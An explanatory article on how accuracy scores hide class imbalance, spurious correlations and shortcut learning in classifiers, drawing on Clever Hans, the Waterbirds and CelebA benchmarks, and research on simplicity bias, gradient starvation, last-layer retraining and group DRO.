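# How Accuracy Scores Hide Biases, Spurious Correlations and False Generalisations in Machine-Learning Models

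## What accuracy measures and what can stay hidden behind it

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cat" or "dog", or patients' records into "ill" or "healthy". Its developers collect examples, have people label them with the right answers, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule to fit them, rather than writing the rule by hand. They usually judge the resulting model by its accuracy, which is the share of a test set of fresh examples that it labels correctly. Accuracy is an aggregate metric, meaning one number that summarises performance over the whole test set. A model can score very well on it and still mislabel nearly every patient of one kind, or depend on a coincidence in the photographs that will not hold next year.

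### Training, testing and the usual metrics

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the algorithm feeds the model an example, compares the output with the label, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. The labels specify the right answer for each example but not how the model should reach it.

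A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is poor evidence of how well it will handle new ones. Developers therefore shuffle their data and hold part of it back as a test set. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes the score on this test set as an estimate of the expected loss on a random future example. The estimate is sound only for future examples of the same kind, because a random split makes the training and test sets two samples from one source, collected under the same conditions. Such test data are called in-distribution. Data from a different source or different conditions (another hospital, another country, photographs taken at night) are out-of-distribution, and the test score does not guarantee similar performance on them.

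A test set that many teams compete on is called a benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating models. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that such figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. In image classification, the ranking of the models did carry over.

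Accuracy can mislead even about performance on the test set itself. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) gives the standard example, a disease that affects 2% of people. If 200 people in a test set of 10,000 are ill, a program that always answers "healthy" is correct for the other 9,800. It scores 98% but detects none of the people who are ill.

Suppose a second model finds 160 of the 200 patients and raises a false alarm for 490 of the 9,800 healthy people. It classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its accuracy is 94.7%, which is lower than the useless program's. Other metrics more sensibly rank the second model higher.

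| Metric | What it counts | Always answers "healthy" | Finds 160 of 200 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers out of all answers | 98% | 94.7% |
| Precision | Truly ill people among those the model calls ill | Undefined (it calls nobody ill) | 24.6% |
| Recall | People the model calls ill among those who truly are | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | The harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0 | 0.38 |
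| AUC | How well the model ranks ill people above healthy ones | 0.5 | 0.875 |

AUC needs a little more explanation. Most classifiers output a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the answer is "ill". A low threshold catches more patients and alarms more healthy people. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the share of healthy people falsely alarmed, for every possible threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting half. A program that gives everyone the same score gets 0.5, the same as a coin toss. (The 0.875 in the table assumes that the second model outputs only "ill" or "healthy".)

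Minhas and his co-authors also warn against AUC when one class is rare, and the second model shows why. Three out of four of its alarms are false, even though its AUC of 0.875 looks respectable. If half the population were ill, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 94%, and the AUC would not change. AUC depends on rates within each class, so it doesn't reflect what share of people are healthy. Google's *Machine Learning Crash Course* cautions that precision, in turn, means little when a test set has only one or two positive cases.

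Imbalance this severe is common. The card-payment data in TensorFlow's *Classification on imbalanced data* contain 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, so a model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be 99.83% accurate.

Recall exposes the useless program because the patients are in the test set and the program gets them wrong. But all five metrics only compare outputs with labels, so none of them can show that a model reached a right answer in the wrong way.

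### A horse that gave the right answers

The best-known case of right answers reached in the wrong way is that of Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting in 1904. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with a hoof and also seemed to read, spell and recognise musical tones. That September a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, watched von Osten closely for signals and concluded that there were no tricks.

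In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Shown numerals on cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 trials with an informed questioner and in 8% of the 49 without one. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

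The cue was posture. People who set Hans a problem leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, then gave a barely visible upward jerk of the head when the count reached the right number. Years of bread and carrots as rewards had trained Hans to start tapping at the lean and stop at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by deliberately causing wrong answers. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20 times.

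The tap counts at the exhibitions were correct, and Hans was right nearly every time when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. The mistake was to infer from this score that he could do arithmetic. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in machine-learning models that rely on backgrounds, textures or secondary objects instead of what the label is about.

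*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms with a standard example, in which a model must sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A core feature is one that is relevant to the intended task, here the bird's shape and plumage. The background is not a core feature, but it predicts the label fairly well because waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Such a link is a spurious correlation, which holds in the data at hand but is not part of the intended task and may fail elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation and succeeds on the usual test data. Hans used one, and so does a model that labels a bird a waterbird because there is water behind it.

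Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so even a perfect sample of the world's birds would contain that correlation. But if the only photographer who signs pictures happened to supply the waterbirds, a signature in the corner would predict "waterbird" only in that collection. More careful sampling would remove the correlation with signatures but not the one with water.

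A group is a subset of cases that share an attribute, or a combination of label and attribute. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the combination, which gives four groups in the bird example: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model performs worst. If the model classifies birds by the background, that group will be either waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

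### What makes a correlation "spurious"

All of this assumes that someone can say which features belong to the task, but researchers disagree on how to decide that. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises from chance or a third factor. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the moon's phase drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable enough that a model could predict the tidal range from the brightness fairly well.

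Machine-learning researchers mostly use other definitions. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal criterion in only 12. Four other criteria were far more common, and many papers used more than one.

The most common criterion, found in 126 papers, was generalisability, meaning that a model should use correlations that also hold on data it has not seen. Authors rarely specify the conditions under which a correlation should hold, but the criterion needs them. Every correlation fails under some imaginable conditions, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make them all spurious.

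Relevance came next, in 104 papers. It requires a model to use only information that bears on the task, but what counts as relevant depends on how the task is defined. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, files a picture of a person holding up a fish under "tench", the name of the fish. The person is irrelevant because the list of labels doesn't include "angler". A different list could make the person the subject to be recognised.

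Harmfulness (80 papers) rules out correlations that lead to social or ethical harm. Human-likeness (53 papers) rules out cues that a person doing the same job would not use, such as skin texture instead of shape for recognising an animal. This last criterion fits medicine poorly, because developers there often hope to do better than the doctor and might welcome a cue that no doctor uses.

These criteria can conflict over the same correlation. Much online abuse targets minorities, so comments that mention a minority are more often toxic than comments that do not. Bell and Wang describe this link as true and stable. A toxicity filter that uses it meets the standard of generalisability, because the link will still hold in new data, but fails the standard of harmfulness, because the filter will penalise people for innocent mentions of who they are. Bell and Wang cite research in which such systems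 rated neutral words like "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic. More data would not settle this conflict, because someone has to decide what the filter is for.

Gardner and colleagues argued in 2021 that in a language task any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, since context can always reverse what the word contributes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this misses a difference between words, using the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative.

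He makes the point precise with an artificial language. Reviews discuss either pizza or sushi, equally often, and half of all reviews are positive. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly topic and sentiment are correlated. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each make up (1+α)/4 of the total, and the other two combinations each make up (1−α)/4. The probability that a pizza review is positive is then (1+α)/2. At α = 0.8 this is 90%, so the word "pizza" predicts a positive label even though swapping the food never changes the sentiment of any sentence.

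Conversely, a word can affect a review's sentiment without correlating with it. Suppose half the positive reviews contain "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones contain "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in both classes and predicts nothing by itself, yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of the sentence. Measuring correlations therefore cannot identify which ones are spurious. Eisenstein concludes that this takes knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that swapping the actors' names should not change a film review's sentiment.

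The definition in the bird example combines relevance with generalisability and covers most of the faults researchers have documented. It does not cover correlations like the one in the toxicity filter, which are stable and predictive but may still be unacceptable.

### Three ways a fault stays hidden

**The test data show the fault, but the average hides it.** Suppose a test set has 1,000 bird photographs, 50 of them showing waterbirds on land, and a model gets 40 of those 50 wrong along with 10 of the rest. Its accuracy is 95% overall but only 20% on waterbirds on land. The program that calls everyone healthy is a similar case. In both, the developer can find the fault in the existing test results by breaking the score down by group or class.

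**The cases that would reveal the fault are missing from the test data.** Minhas and colleagues imagine a classifier for cats and dogs whose cat pictures all date from daytime and whose dog pictures all date from night. The model may learn to measure brightness. A random split puts the same pattern into the test set, so the score is high, and breaking it down does not help, because there is no cat at night to get wrong. The exhibitions of Hans had this defect whenever the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. Only new cases can expose such a fault, and someone has to suspect brightness, or posture, before going out to collect them. (Leakage, where information in the data lifts the score above what real use would give, can hide faults in this way too.)

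**Models that use different rules can get the same accuracy on the test data.** In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, while moons were smaller and always appeared at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules give the right answers on both these pictures and in-distribution test pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by position. The network had learned to go by position, and it did no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the objects around.

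As with the cats and dogs, the test set lacks the pictures that would reveal the fault. But here, a network that had learned shape would have earned the same score as the one that learned position, so the score gives a developer no reason to choose the sound model over the faulty one. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training and test data equally well. A single new test may not be enough to separate them. Pictures with objects of random size would expose a model that counts white pixels, but a model that relies on position would still get every one right if the stars and moons kept their usual corners.

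## Why training settles on shortcuts

A network that tells stars from moons by position can reach the same training loss as one that uses shape. Training only lowers the average loss, and using the intended feature, shape, would not lower it further. If a shortcut carries extra information about the label, using it can lower the loss further than the intended feature would alone. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression models, which implies that relying on a spurious correlation can improve in-distribution performance.

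That explains why training can settle on a shortcut, but not why it so often does when the core feature would fit the data just as well.

### An example with two features

Suppose a model must output a number z from two inputs, a core feature that equals z and a shortcut that equals 3z in all the training data. The model multiplies the core feature by a weight a and the shortcut by a weight b, then adds the results to get (a + 3b)z. It is right on every training example whenever a + 3b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (1, 0), which uses only the core feature.

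Training starts from (0, 0) with squared error as the loss. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, a procedure called gradient descent. Changing b affects the output three times as much as changing a by the same amount, so every step moves b three times as far as a. With a step size that halves the error each time, the weights move to (0.05, 0.15), then (0.075, 0.225), and continue towards (0.1, 0.3), where the loss is zero and training stops.

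The trained model gets 0.1z from the core feature and 0.9z from the shortcut, so 90% of its prediction comes from the shortcut. If the shortcut later flips sign to −3z, the model outputs 0.1z − 0.9z = −0.8z. A model with weights (1, 0), which uses only the core feature, would still output z.

The shortcut predicts no better than the core feature here, and it gets more weight only because its values are larger. Of all the pairs of weights that fit the data, (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares, 0.1 compared with 1 for (1, 0). In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent starting from zero always finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Several explanations of shortcuts depend on a similar tendency towards small weights.

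Real data usually contain exceptions to the shortcut. If the shortcut equals −3z in 5% of the training examples, only the weights (1, 0) fit every example. But the weights (0.1, 0.3) still eliminate 84% of the model's initial mean squared error, so the model can achieve most of the improvement while still relying on the shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

Features also differ in how complicated a rule they require. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured this by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. A feature needs one piece if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, and four if the classes alternate in five bands, though both features can predict the label perfectly.

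A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function. Shah and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. Their data had one feature that separates the classes with a single cut, one that separates them into three bands, and many features of pure noise. They proved that training builds up the weights on the single-cut feature and barely moves those on the three-band feature from their random starting values, even though either feature alone would be enough to classify the data. Researchers call this reliance on the simpler feature simplicity bias.

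To find out which features larger networks used, the experimenters randomised some features across the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. Randomising the simplest feature left the networks guessing, but randomising all the complex ones together, even when there were 249 of them, did not lower accuracy. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly using only the digits. When trained on the vehicles alone, one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

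Training can settle on a simple feature even when more complex features would predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues built data with a single-cut feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels and seven-band features that could predict all of them. Networks trained on these data relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test set, whereas networks trained without it reached 100%. The lack of credit for the intended feature cannot explain this result, because using the complex features would have lowered the average loss.

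These are artificial datasets, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a general definition of a feature and rigorously established the bias for that type of network. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), simplicity bias can also harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model.

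### Gradient starvation

One proposed mechanism comes from cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For each example, the gradient on the model's score for the right label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. The gradient is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99, which is fifty times smaller. Once a shortcut has brought most examples to 99%, they contribute very little to learning anything else. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

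In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens with cross-entropy loss in networks so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their weights. The proof covers two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap in the same examples.

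They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs to keep the model from becoming too confident. They tested it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Another test used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. The model trained with spectral decoupling still learned the colour, but it also learned the shapes. Pezeshki and colleagues compare this to a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but the network can then find the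 best moves without learning chess.

However, the coloured digits are weak evidence for starvation specifically. A quarter of the images were deliberately mislabelled, so shape could predict only 75% of the training labels and colour was the better predictor. Lowering the average loss would favour colour with or without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned their method on the test conditions, which they acknowledge a developer could not normally do.

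### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why models rely on shortcuts even when the core feature would be enough. In their tasks, the core feature predicts every label and needs only a straight boundary, while the shortcut is right only most of the time. For example, when a model learns to tell cows from camels, the background is a shortcut if most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand.

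Their first analysis concerns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. It has the smallest weights of any classifier that gets every example right by at least a fixed amount. Gradient descent moves towards it when a straight boundary can separate the classes. If the data consist of four points (a cow and a camel on each background), this classifier ignores the background completely.

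Nagarajan and colleagues found on two image datasets that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. They suspect this is because larger datasets contain more hard cases. Only a few examples contradict the shortcut, so using the core feature to fit just those takes much smaller weights than using it to fit the whole dataset. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for most examples and puts modest weights on the core feature to fit the exceptions. The researchers call this imbalance a geometric skew.

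Let r be the size of the core weights that the exceptions need, divided by the size that the whole dataset needs. For linear classifiers and a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, they proved that the shortcut's weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

At r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then changes the output by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify examples that the classifier had classified correctly with a margin of 1. At r = 1, the upper limit on w is zero, so the shortcut has no influence.

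A statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have about the same loss and affect the weights about equally. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of them, the net update to its weight is proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95% and zero when p is 50%. Later steps can undo this early reliance on the shortcut, but by then the gradients are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the relative contribution at t = 1,000 doesn't halve until t = 1,000,000.

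To test this on neural networks, they made two copies of every image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but the networks still relied more on the shortcut, with both digits and photographs.

Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that linear classifiers do not fail on these easy tasks when neither skew is present. They do not claim this for deep networks or harder tasks, where they expect other causes of failure as well.

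### The effect of model size

A model with enough parameters can memorise exceptions, so it doesn't need to learn a rule that covers them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, including the blond men. As the networks grew, their average error fell, but their worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60%. The large networks classified every blond man in the training set correctly but often misclassified new ones.

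Small models are not safe in general, though. Without the reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every size.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the effect to the number of examples that a model must memorise under each rule. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training examples contradict the shortcut, while the core feature is so noisy that it points to the wrong label in 160. A model then has to memorise 160 examples if it uses the core feature, but only 50 if it uses the shortcut. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, so the tendency towards small weights favours the shortcut.

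"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" (Sagawa et al., 2020) proves that adding features can increase a linear classifier's error on the worst group. The classifier has one core feature, one shortcut, and noise features it can use to memorise training examples. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the shortcut, and that the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. With enough noise features, worst-group error is then at least two thirds, which is worse than random guessing, whereas it can stay below a quarter with none. In the paper's simulations, when the groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse.

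This suggested throwing data away as a remedy. Discarding CelebA images until all groups were equally large left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on that remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on everything. The two networks had about the same average error.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses the speed of learning with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so researchers can use it to predict what those networks will learn quickly.

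An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the examples that the kernel only rescales, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. With squared error, the part of the error that follows an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the eigenvalue, η the learning rate and t the training time. The model therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

The two-feature example with 5% exceptions has eigenvalues of about 9.8 and 0.17. The larger one corresponds to a mixture of the features in which the shortcut dominates, and the smaller one to a mixture that shifts weight from the shortcut to the core feature. Gradient descent would eventually reach (1, 0), but it learns the second mixture about 56 times more slowly than the first.

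Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks trained on clustered data, the directions pointing to the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, those are the clusters where the shortcut holds. They also proved that these directions keep more influence after training, provided the examples within a cluster vary. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data has a weight of π/(v + π), where v is the average variance. With v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.09. With no variance, both weights are 1.

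They also showed that a very strong penalty in spectral decoupling produces the same boundary as squared error, and that this boundary still favours the large clusters. The tendency towards a large margin therefore cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues also analysed a more realistic network, the common image classifier ResNet-18, on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a standard test made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. But they had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the measurement helps explain a known shortcut but might not find an unknown one. They add that a large eigenvalue does not always mean a large final influence when the cluster centres lie at different distances from the origin.

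Networks can learn a shortcut from very few examples, so explanations that require the shortcut to hold for most of the data do not cover every case. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern of random pixels to between one and three images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or more. That was enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy on unmodified test images hardly changed, so the ordinary score did not reveal the association.

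### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the core feature, or it may have learned it and given it too little weight, as in the two-feature example. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze the earlier layers, and replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so no new set of weights could recover the core feature if the frozen layers had not extracted it.

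| Dataset and task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
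| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

These results were about as good as those of methods that need group labels for the entire training set. In a more extreme test, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird pictures whose background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the scenery was overriding that in its predictions.

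They also trained models on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with the digit as the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could recover the core feature well if the lower half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but less well if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in at most 99% of cases, a new last layer could recover the core feature in all versions. Shah and colleagues were right that the outputs did not depend on the complex feature, but much of the information about it was often still in the network.

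*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness, but other papers have limited the claim that the network has already learned the core feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, confirmed that ordinary training yields features about as good as those from specialised methods, but found that their quality depends heavily on the network's design and pretraining. The Waterbirds network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned some of its bird features there. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical case in which a two-layer image network learns the spurious feature quickly and barely learns the core feature. Hameed, Nanfack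 and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy.

Medical images exposed a different problem. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. It also lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group. Some of the units that the new last layer kept responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when there was one. Reweighting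 cannot separate two features that share a unit. (This finding rests on activation maps, which Le and colleagues caution may be inaccurate.)

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works even when the held-out set is not fully balanced. They varied the group balance of the training and held-out sets separately. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and ordinary training on equally balanced data gave similar worst-group accuracy. Some variants need no group labels because they give more weight to held-out examples that the first model handles badly, which roughly balances the groups. This works only if some held-out examples contradict the shortcut.

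## How an average hides the groups and cases that fail

Overall accuracy is a weighted sum. If group g makes up a share π_g of the test set, and the model labels a share a_g of that group correctly, the overall accuracy is

A = π₁a₁ + π₂a₂ + … + π_k a_k.

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the test cases and another makes up 5%. Model A is right on 98% of the large group and 60% of the small one, so its average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%. Model B is right on 97% and 85%, which gives 96.4%. The models' averages differ by only 0.3 points, but their accuracies on the small group differ by 25 points.

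One point of accuracy on the large group counts as much here as 19 points on the small one, so a model with 99% accuracy on the large group and 41% on the small one would also average 96.1%. The average sets a lower limit on the small group's accuracy, because accuracy on the large group cannot exceed 100%. If the average is A and the small group's share is π, the limit is (A − (1 − π))/π. With an average of 96% and a share of 5%, the limit is 20%. With the same average and a share of 4% or less, the model could get every case in the small group wrong.

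Reporting accuracy by group solves this problem, but sampling error can be large for a small group. A test set of 1,000 cases would contain only 50 from the small group. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n cases is √(a(1 − a)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. If the measured accuracy on 50 cases is 60%, the interval extends about 14 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 370 cases from the small group, which would require a random test set of about 7,400.

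Even with only 50 cases, the 25-point gap between models A and B is too large to be explained by chance, while the 0.3-point gap between their averages could easily be due to chance.

The lowest accuracy measured across many small groups tends to underestimate the model's true accuracy on that group. If a model is truly 80% accurate on each of twenty groups, and the test set has 50 cases from each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be around 70%.

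### Waterbirds

The best-known demonstration of such a gap is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds were oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background, which left 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures.

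In the test set, by contrast, half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, which gave the researchers enough rare cases to measure. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each of the four groups by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2% in that average, so a model that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points.

A network trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The two figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for blond hair in CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. In training, all these models had classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly, so a developer who split only the training results by group would not have found the problem.

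### Training for the worst group

If L_g(θ) is the average training loss on group g for a model with parameters θ, the objective of ordinary training is

minimise over θ: π₁L₁(θ) + π₂L₂(θ) + … + π_k L_k(θ).

Sagawa and colleagues studied an alternative called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ).

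This objective doesn't weight groups by their share of the data, so a group of 56 pictures can matter as much as one of 3,498. It also limits the average loss under any other mix of the same groups, because a weighted average of the group losses can't exceed the largest one.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example and multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the example. It then rescales the weights so they add up to one and updates the model, scaling the update by the group's weight. Groups with a high loss count for more in training until the model does better on them.

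At first, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 41.1% with either objective. Once a large network has memorised its training set, its training loss is almost zero even for the worst group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. The researchers therefore prevented memorisation by either strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. The results for Waterbirds were as follows.

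| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, default settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, one pass through the data | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the last two rows, the model with the slightly higher average is wrong on 93% of its worst group, and the other is wrong on 14%. The penalty and early stopping did not help by themselves, because a network that cannot memorise loses accuracy somewhere, and under the ordinary objective it loses it on the rare group.

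Models also generalise worse from training to test data on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. When training also used the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

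### Choosing among trained models

Developers usually try many settings and save versions of a model at different points in training. They keep the version that scores best on a validation set, a further set of held-out examples. Choosing by average accuracy can undo what group DRO achieved, because a small gain on the large groups can raise the average even when accuracy on the small groups falls.

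In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing a model on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each training method and dataset. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, was 80.5% when they chose models by worst-group validation accuracy and 65.6% when they chose by average validation accuracy. Ordinary training reached 73.5% when they chose by worst-group accuracy. Changing the selection rule therefore made a 14.9-point difference for group DRO, about twice the 7-point difference between group DRO and ordinary training.

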